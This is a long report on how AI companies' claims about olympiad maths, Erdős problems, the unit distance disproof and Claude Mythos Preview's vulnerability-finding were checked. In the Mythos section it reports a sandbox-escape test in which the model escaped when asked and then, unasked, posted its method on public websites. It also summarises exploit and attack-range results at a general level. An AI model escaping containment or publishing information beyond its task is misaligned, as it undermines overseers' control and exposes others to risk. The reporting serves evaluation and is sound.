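The official marking has its own weaknesses. Coordinators normally apply the mark scheme, hear from each team's leader and consult one another for consistency. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* warned that reading a script from a laptop at a party was nothing like this process, and was sceptical of any claim that coordinators had verified a result. *IMO 2025* went further and called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". Neither names DeepMind, and confirmation from Dolinar, the IMO president, is stronger evidence than a remark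 from a coordinator at a party, but his quoted statement does not explain how the coordinators did the marking.

In the closing-day statement, Dolinar also said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used, whether people had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. It could say only that a correct proof is valid, whoever or whatever produced it. DeepMind's official score is therefore good evidence that the five proofs are correct, but readers have to trust DeepMind's account of how the model produced them, just as they have to trust OpenAI's.

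Harmonic avoided human markers by posting Lean proofs of five problems, but the translation of the problems into Lean then became the weak point. In *IMO 2025 problem statements* (2025), Myers noted that all five problems outside geometry asked contestants to determine something, such as a number. A Lean theorem must state the answer, so a reader needs to know whether the AI or a person supplied that answer. Companies could also try several translations until one suited their model. Myers published his own versions and said that companies would deserve criticism for evading comparison if they didn't use a common set.

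### Tao's case for fixing the conditions first

Terence Tao argued that a score means little unless readers know the conditions behind it. He imagined a human team whose leader gradually relaxes the rules. The students get several days instead of four and a half hours, work together, or use textbooks and computer algebra. The leader rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, gives hints, and submits only the best of six attempts. If every attempt fails, the team withdraws and nobody hears that it took part. Students who might not reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these relaxed ones. Tao therefore declined to comment on any self-reported result "for which the methodology was not disclosed in advance of the competition", as quoted in Asher's *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025), another thread on the Lean forum. He added that he was not criticising any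 particular company.

The companies addressed part of Tao's list, but only after the contest. Both said their models had worked in ordinary language within the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. Google said it had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on how to approach IMO questions, and that the model explored several lines of thought in parallel. Neither company said how much computing power it had used, which matters because a large system can do years of work during one exam session.

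It is harder to judge how the submitted solutions were selected. The mathematician Emily Riehl pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that models often generate many solutions and submit the one they rate highest. Myers considered this acceptable if the AI made the choice itself and kept within a reasonable length, but not if staff picked the best of a hundred attempts. Epoch AI says both gold-medal models were limited to one submission per problem, but nobody outside the companies could check what had happened before that submission.

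Fixing the conditions in advance would also have exposed failures. The IMO publishes a student's mark even when it is zero, but a company whose model did badly could say nothing.

Tao's objection applies most strongly to comparisons between two models or between a model and a student. It casts less doubt on the basic result. Most people would still fail the IMO with extra time and five teammates of similar ability, so generous conditions alone do not explain five correct proofs. Human help with the ideas would explain them, but nobody has produced evidence of such help.

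### Whether the result taught anything

Epoch AI accepted both scores but argued that they revealed little about new AI capabilities, because of an unlucky mix of problems. It used a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth 50. An IMO usually has two hard problems, but this one had only one. Since 2000, Chen had given just two other IMO problems a rating of 50.

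AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five that the gold-medal models solved. In May 2025 Google reported that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, had solved one rated 40. The gold-medal models had no chance to show progress in the gap between problems rated 25 and 50. Epoch also read their proofs and found little sign of creativity. Problem 3, the hardest they solved, gives a divisibility condition that holds for every pair of positive whole numbers, and trying prime numbers in it leads to most of the solution.

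This argument is weak in one respect, because Chen's scale measures difficulty for people. Chen had rated Problem 1 the easiest of the six, but Epoch itself reports that no publicly available model solved it when MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, tried them on the 2025 paper. The problem asks how straight lines can cover a triangle of points. A person can see that one line must run along a side and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle. The gold-medal models used paragraphs of algebra to reach the same step. Solving at least one of the "easy" problems was therefore a real advance over the models the public could use.

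The argument also includes little about how large the change in reliability was. The best public model scored no more than 13 of 42 points, according to Tomorrow's World Today, even though MathArena let each model choose its best answer from 32 candidates. Producing five proofs in a row takes much more reliability than sometimes finding one. If a model solves each of five problems half the time, and success on one does not affect the others, it will solve all five only about 3% of the time. To have an even chance of solving all five, it needs a success rate of about 87% on each.

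Epoch conceded that reliability was the real accomplishment, especially since a computer cannot easily check proofs in ordinary language. It also cited a claim that the public Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach gold with a better harness and no extra training. But the people who made that claim had given the model hints, such as telling it to use induction on Problem 1. Epoch was right that the 2025 scores gave almost no evidence about ability on the hardest problems, but its title understates what they showed about the rest.

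### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 contest ended in Shanghai on Monday 20 July. By Wednesday the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, had announced that its model dots-note-3.0 had scored 42 out of 42. According to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), the model was still in beta and the company planned to release it openly "in the near future". Huawei announced a perfect score for its Celia system the same day.

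According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and then had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. This is closer to the procedure Myers wanted, but the description comes from a contestant, and the report quotes no organiser confirming either score.

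In 2026 a week's wait would have lasted until 27 July, but both companies announced their results within two days. It is unclear whether the organisers had dropped the request or shortened it, or whether the companies ignored it. The 2025 closing-day statement had discussed AI at length, but the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 Concludes in Shanghai* (2026) does not mention AI. OpenAI was on friendlier terms with the organisers by then, and it offered free ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to that year's gold medallists.

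The 2026 exam was probably a better test of the hardest skills. The cutoff for a gold medal fell from 35 points to 29. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), only one of the six British students scored more than one point on Problem 3, and only that student did so on Problem 6. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the 2026 exam had two very hard problems, while the 2025 exam had one. A perfect score in 2026 therefore fills much of the gap that Epoch had complained about.

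Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and reported that all four scored a perfect 42. The test was informal, but it suggests that an official perfect score no longer set a model apart.

Other contests took note of the trouble in 2025. When the committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics, the equivalent contest for programming, discussed inviting AI companies, a member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO (*IC 2025 Jul minutes*, 2025). The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence's *Rules & Format* for its 2026 contest set out how organisers would evaluate and rank AI models and how the results would be published, so that companies could read the terms before entering.

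## From the retracted Erdős claim to the unit distance disproof

Unlike an olympiad solution, a proof that settles an open research problem has to be new as well as correct. OpenAI made three announcements about research problems between October 2025 and May 2026, and the checking went differently each time.

### How "listed as open" became "unsolved"

Paul Erdős posed some 1,200 problems, ranging from throwaway questions to ones that shaped whole fields. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues them and marks which are open. On the site, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a paper that solves the problem.

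On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search", according to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). Bubeck said the model had just "solved" (his quotation marks) Erdős Problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke followed up by crediting the model with identifying ten problems "listed as open" and making "significant partial progress" on another eleven. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then told a wider audience that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all "open for decades".

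Weil's post was false because it called the problems "previously unsolved". The Decoder blamed the phrase "found solutions", which Bubeck had also used and which can mean either working solutions out or looking them up. But a post saying that GPT-5 found solutions to ten problems listed as open would have been true, though easy to misread. Bloom's website can list a problem as open even when the literature contains a solution, whereas nobody can look up the solution to an unsolved problem. Calling the problems "previously unsolved" therefore ruled out the only reading on which the claim was correct.

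Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found papers he personally had not known about. Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil deleted the post and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Messaging Bloom beforehand would probably have prevented the episode.

GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that Bloom, who maintains the list, had missed. Mathematicians in different fields often use different names for the same thing, so a solution can go unnoticed for decades in a paper that never mentions Erdős. Bloom said the model's literature searching was "already useful and impressive enough" without being described as something else.

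Later claims about Erdős problems were worded with more care. In January 2026 the AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős Problem #728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) called it the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system had solved autonomously, "with no prior literature found as of the date of this writing". That qualification reports the outcome of a search, so it stays true even if someone later finds an older proof, which was a real risk. In February, Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reported that a recent proof from the start-up Axiom Math had turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result.

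### Ten questions with encrypted answers

Testers can avoid the problem of forgotten papers by asking questions whose answers have never been published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) used ten such questions, released on 5 February 2026. The 11 mathematicians took them from their own current research. Most were lemmas, which are smaller results proved on the way to a theorem, and each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The team uploaded encrypted answers and promised to unlock them on 13 February, so entrants could not read them early and the team could not quietly change them.

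The team took no funding for the project, and none of its members worked for or advised an AI company during it. One of them, Daniel Spielman of Yale, complained to Scientific American that almost all papers about using language models came from the companies that made the models. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he said.

Abouzaid and colleagues warned that their list was not yet a benchmark, because ten questions were too few and they had no formal grading scheme. Their precautions also had gaps. They had tried candidate questions on models from OpenAI, which kept the chats for 30 days, and Google, which kept them for three, even with the option to share data for training turned off. After the answers came out, it emerged that an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, a Fields Medallist on the team, contained a sketch of the first proof, and that a proof nearly identical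 to the ninth already existed. Like Bloom, these specialists had missed a published proof, even though they chose the questions from their own research.

In the team's own tests, publicly available models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only the proofs for the ninth and tenth were correct, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

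### OpenAI's six proofs, then five

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten questions on 14 February, at about the time the official answers came out. The attempts came from an internal model still in training. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six of them had "a high chance of being correct". That same day, mathematicians pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six.

Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI lowered the number to at least five, naming problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Based on the official commentary and other people's analysis, it now believed its attempt at problem 2 was wrong. This failure was much milder than the one in October because Pachocki had given an estimate and the company had published the full attempts, which specialists could check.

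It was harder to settle how much of the work the model had done. Howlett reported that First Proof's rules excluded human mathematical input. OpenAI described its supervision as "limited", but its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they also asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts.

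Suggesting a strategy is mathematical help, even when the model came up with it, because someone has to judge which attempts were promising. A request for clarification can also go beyond editing, since an expert who finds a step unclear may have found a gap, which the model then gets a second chance to fill. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". First Proof had asked that entrants ideally provide complete transcripts, but OpenAI supplied an appendix of prompts and examples meant to simulate its staff's interactions with the model.

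*The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a newsletter article, calls this human input strictly against the rules. That is fair, although the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules in the first round. The five proofs are stronger evidence of what a model can do with OpenAI researchers guiding it than of what it can do alone.

Nobody officially marked the first round. By March, five proofs from OpenAI and six from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Between them, the two companies had solved as many as eight problems, at least partially, while people using public models had together solved three. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* listed possible reasons for the gap: stronger unreleased models, better harnesses, or undisclosed help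 from mathematicians. Google said its approach involved "absolutely no human intervention", but outsiders could not confirm this. In June, Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, still put the total at about six to eight of the ten problems when she spoke to Johnson (2026) for *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

### A second round under the organisers' control

First Proof ran the second round itself. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group collected ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. It accepted only systems built on models available to the public. Each system received the problems as a file and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further contact. First Proof started the runs on its own cloud account and published the logs, so there was little reason to suspect human help.

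Four teams took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt for each problem. The other three were academic groups that had built harnesses around public models. ProofCouncil came mainly from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Momus from Princeton.

Thirty specialists graded the solutions at Harvard in early June. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals. Two or three referees read each solution, much as they would for a journal. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without further review.

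At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The best attempts at two others needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on Problem 4, a geometry problem. Judging by First Proof's later figures, the ProofCouncil harness answered seven correctly and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro five. ProofCouncil's run cost about $3,200, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Timeouts corrupted parts of Momus's run, so its weak result is little evidence of the underlying model's ability.

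The best work was original. One system solved Problem 5, which concerns a randomly disturbed equation, by a different route from the authors' own, and its solution impressed the referees. Elsewhere the systems explained routine steps in great detail but treated the hard ones too briefly, and they sometimes cited papers that did not contain the claimed result.

Referees could not grade a correct, comprehensible solution below "minor revisions" for bad citations, so a pass covered the mathematics but not the scholarship. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a proof of a closely related theorem that the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, had already published, so their success was again partly a literature search. This time, though, ProofCouncil never cited its source, even though it followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, down to the labels on the parts of the diagrams. The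 organisers wrote that a human who submitted such a solution would have faced a charge of plagiarism.

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave money to First Proof. Its report disclosed the donations, whereas the FrontierMath paper did not at first disclose its company funding. First Proof's organisers did not use company donations to pay the editors or directors.

The strict rules excluded the unreleased model behind OpenAI's February proofs, so the cleanest test of research mathematics did not cover the systems that companies were making their largest claims about. Public systems caught up quickly. In the First Proof round of October 2026, ProofCouncil answered nine of ten problems correctly, and every problem was solved by at least one system.

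### The unit distance conjecture

Three weeks before those June results, OpenAI announced a much bigger result from another unreleased model. The result concerned a question Erdős asked in 1946. If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

A row of n evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a large square grid gives about 2n. In a grid with spacing 1, a point in the middle has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 5² equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns the distances of 5 into distances of 1, which gives about 6n pairs. For each size of grid, Erdős chose a distance whose square splits into two squares in especially many ways, which makes the number of pairs grow a little faster than n.

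Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs would be at most n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n grows. Mathematicians had proved only a much weaker limit, in 1984, with a power of 4/3.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. The original proof gave no value for δ, but OpenAI reported that Will Sawin of Princeton had shown that 0.014 works. The exact rate of growth remained unknown, because the upper limit on the exponent was still 4/3.

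Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with a series of ever larger number systems. Each contains many numbers of absolute value 1, and adding one of these to a point moves it exactly one unit. If f is the size of the system (strictly, half its degree), the construction yields at most A^f points and, up to a factor of two, at least B^f pairs one unit apart, where A and B stay the same as f grows. If B is larger than A, the number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, apart from that factor. This power is fixed and above 1, as the disproof requires. The remaining difficulty is to show that suitable systems of unlimited size exist, and number theorists already had the tools for that.

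### What the outside mathematicians vouched for

On the same day, OpenAI published *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians. The nine include Bloom, who had corrected the company in October, Sawin, and the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers. One reference has an access date of 9 May, so the work was probably under way at least 11 days before the announcement. The acknowledgements list research grants and other support, none of it from OpenAI.

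The nine mathematicians vouched most firmly for the theorem. Their paper contains its own complete proof, which is shorter and somewhat more general than the model's, so a reader can accept the result without relying on OpenAI's text. Bloom wrote that the model's original proof was "completely valid". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had checked it at the request of two OpenAI researchers and was soon convinced. Each of the nine signed a separate commentary, and not all offered the same assurance. Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in number theory to assess the proof in detail.

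The nine did not watch the run, so they could not vouch for how the model had produced the disproof. According to a footnote, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. This claim must rest on OpenAI's account. The model's written reasoning, which the public received only in abridged form, provides some supporting evidence, and several of the nine discuss it. Arul Shankar described how the model ran quickly through a wide range of ideas, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea.

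The paper also did not report how often the model had failed. OpenAI disclosed that it had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but not how many it attempted or solved. Melanie Matchett Wood wrote in the companion paper that the result does not show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The historian Rodrigo Ochigame said that the company had "disclosed nothing" about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources, as quoted in Roberts (2026), *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution*. That slightly overstates the case, since OpenAI published a chart of how often its models solved this problem with different amounts of computing. But the chart cannot show how selective the announcement was, because OpenAI made the chart after learning that the problem was solvable.

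The unit distance problem was very unlikely to have a forgotten solution like those behind Weil's mistaken claim. Noga Alon believed that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems a month earlier. But Wood noted that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas. First Proof's referees found the same fault a few weeks later.

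The nine disagreed somewhat about how impressive the disproof was. Wood believed that the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if gathered a month earlier to look for one. That still gives the model a lot of credit, because hardly anyone thought a counterexample existed. Gowers had never considered looking for one, and Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed, partly because the kind of number system that works is so hard to handle. Gowers suspected that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find the argument, but he would still have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

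### Checks before and after the announcement

| | October 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's claim | GPT-5 found solutions to ten unsolved problems | Six of ten proofs were probably correct | A model disproved the unit distance conjecture |
| Who checked | Bloom | First Proof's organisers and other mathematicians | Nine outside mathematicians |
| When the main check came | After the post | After the post | Before the announcement |
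| What readers could verify that day | That "open" on Bloom's site did not mean unsolved | The written proofs, if they knew the field | The theorem, from two written proofs |
| What they could not verify | Any new proof, since there was none | How much staff had helped | How the model was prompted and how often it failed |

In October and February, outsiders checked the claims in public after the headline number had spread. Bloom could refute the October claim from his knowledge of the site. The February proofs needed specialists in several fields to judge them, and for days nobody could say with confidence how many were right. In May, a reader who knew no number theory could at least rely on nine named people who had vouched for the theorem.

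OpenAI chose those nine people, but any other number theorist could read the same pages. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thought the checking had gone smoothly because the whole argument was only a few pages long, and that fewer people might have volunteered to check a longer one. Releasing many proofs at once gives volunteers far more to check. When OpenAI later released 372 results together, mathematicians set out standards for such announcements.

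## Claude Mythos Preview: a model announced and withheld

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld most of the evidence, because publishing it would have helped attackers. By contrast, when OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture six weeks later, any number theorist could read the proof the same day. Anthropic also withheld the model itself, which was the first for which it published a system card without offering the model for general sale.

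### From a leak to a public release

News of Claude Mythos leaked before Anthropic announced the model. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. The company's publishing system made uploaded files public by default, and Anthropic blamed "human error". In one of the files, a draft launch post, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and said it planned to give defenders access first. Anthropic also wrote that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

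Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers and described it as "a step change". Readers therefore saw the company's boldest claim 12 days before any test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a check it had not run for any earlier model.

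On 7 April Anthropic published the model's system card and a technical post by its security researchers. It also announced Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and a public report within 90 days.

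Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It said in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The policy has no cyber threshold, so readers had no published rule for judging the restriction. Anthropic said only that it would need better safeguards before it could release models of this class widely.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that the company had not yet built the safeguards needed for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

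These two positions may be easier to reconcile than they look. Anthropic had written that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. With Fable 5 it seems to have given up some precision. It blocked the model from cybersecurity tasks and sent those requests to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.

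In mid-June the Trump administration interrupted both releases with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, citing security concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access to its strongest cyber functions. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, and Glasswing's members move to the one called Specialized Access.

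### What outsiders could check on 7 April

Anthropic's central claim was that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic published full technical accounts of a few of these vulnerabilities but provided no evidence that readers could examine for most of them.

The full accounts covered flaws that maintainers had already fixed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. It also described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that companies test heavily. For a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, the model wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the machine.

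A programmer with the right background could compare these accounts with the old code and the fixes to confirm that the flaws were real and that people had missed them for years. But readers had to trust Anthropic's claim that the model had worked almost entirely alone, just as they later had to trust OpenAI's account of how its model had produced the unit distance proof.

Carlini and colleagues were fairly open about the effort involved. They gave the model an isolated copy of each program with its source code and a short request to find a flaw, then ran many copies of the model on different files. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but they warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.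 They also conceded that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

More than 99% of the flaws were still waiting for a fix from maintainers, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some flaws, it published a cryptographic hash instead.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which was 56 characters in Anthropic's post. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With SHA-3, the function Anthropic used, nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file, or to construct two files that share a string. A company can therefore write up a flaw, publish the hash and keep the file private. After the fix, it publishes the file, and anyone can run the function on it and compare the result with the old hash. If they match, the company must have had that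 exact text on the earlier date. (The text has to be hard to guess, or an attacker could write out likely descriptions and test each one.)

Carlini and colleagues listed 15 hashes of unpublished files, for findings that included two browser exploits and a way past a phone's lock screen. They promised to publish each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maintainer. Until the company publishes a file, readers can't check what it contains. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the hashes don't prove anything about the contents and that the files "could be empty".

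A company could also publish hashes of many doubtful findings and later reveal only those that turned out to be right. Anthropic has since moved to a public ledger with a rule against this. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic never removes a hash, and it marks findings that it withdraws or discovers to be duplicates. Readers can therefore count the failures as well as the successes.

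The total of "thousands" had the weakest support, because it was an extrapolation. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic reasoned that, if the remaining findings held up equally well, it had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But it was sending the contractors the findings it considered most severe, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* also criticized the 244-page system card for containing no count of zero-days and no false-positive rate.

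Outsiders could inspect the benchmark tasks but could not repeat the runs. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, in each of ten trials. Anthropic considered the test too easy to be informative. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from descriptions, Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

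### How many of the flaws proved real

Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public tally of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 flaws.

The 94% somewhat overstates the share of useful discoveries, because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and real flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers couldn't normally reach the code. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without this outside review, and it warns that these may include false positives. In November it lowered some of its totals after finding that many of the reported flaws were duplicates of one another.

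Only 12% of the reported flaws have a fix, up from 6% on 22 May, when Anthropic (2026) had counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws. Most of the delay probably reflects a shortage of people rather than bad reports, since maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports. After receiving a correct report, a maintainer still has to write, test and release a repair, and users then have to install it. The security firms have also confirmed many more flaws than Anthropic has yet passed on, because Anthropic has limited capacity to report them.

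The tally supports the claim of thousands of real flaws, but it came months after the claim. It covers a full year and every Claude model, while the April announcement concerned what Mythos Preview found in a few weeks. Its headline figures also include flaws of every severity, whereas Anthropic had claimed thousands of high-severity ones. Glasswing's partners keep separate counts for their own software. According to Anthropic, they had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June, but outsiders have no comparable record of those.

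### The AI Security Institute's tests

A few outside organisations could test the model directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

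The model could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's other range. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for this checkpoint and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The intervals in this table show which true success rates on The Last Ones could plausibly have produced each result.

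| Model | The Last Ones, solved | 95% interval | Cooling Tower, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | None |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | None |

The later checkpoint solved The Last Ones twice as often as the first, but ten attempts each are too few to clearly tell them apart. Any true success rate between 26% and 65% is compatible with both results. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance.

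Cooling Tower adds some evidence that the later checkpoint was stronger, because no model had solved it before. But a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 31%. The average number of steps shows small differences better, because each attempt can end at any of 32 points instead of only passing or failing.

Within weeks of the announcement, a competitor's model, GPT-5.5, matched the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, AISI's main range. The samples were too small to show whether the two models were equally capable, or how far GPT-5.5 was behind the later checkpoint.

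AISI's shorter tasks had become too easy to be useful. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of task a model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task.

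Because neither range had active defenders, AISI began work on new ones with monitoring and live responses to attacks.

The system card also reports two tests of whether the model could escape from an isolated computer, with opposite results. In Anthropic's test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape and send a message to the researcher. The model succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic noted that the model had not reached its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or any internal systems. In a harder test by an outside partner, the model failed to find any new way out of a correctly configured computer with up-to-date software.

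### Replies to the charge of hype

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated, and one of its most striking numbers did come from a weakened target. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview flaws in Firefox that an earlier Claude model had found, and asked it to write working exploits. It succeeded 181 times, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The researchers explained in a footnote that they had tested a part of the browser without the sandbox, which normally confines a successful attack, or its other layers of protection. An attacker who succeeded under these conditions would still be far from controlling a real user's computer.

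The system card is more informative about this test than the launch post. Anthropic ran 250 trials, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes were not 181 different discoveries. When Anthropic removed both flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Across the two versions of the test, it exploited four separate flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The improvement is real, but it is much smaller when measured by separate flaws than by total successes, which were 181 against two.

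*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence on 22 May, using two harder benchmarks that academics had built after the April announcement. On ExploitBench, with V8's own sandbox switched on, Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control for 21 of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 component. This level gives control of one browser tab but not the whole machine. No other model reached it with the same harness. On ExploitGym, with protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws in the intended way, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

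Anthropic ran the Claude trials on both benchmarks itself. For ExploitBench, it gave the results and full transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. One of them, Seunghyun Lee, wrote that Mythos Preview had carried out a plan that he and another expert had once dismissed as too complex. This is weaker evidence than an independent run but much stronger than a score alone, because the people who checked the transcripts knew the tasks and had no part in building the model.

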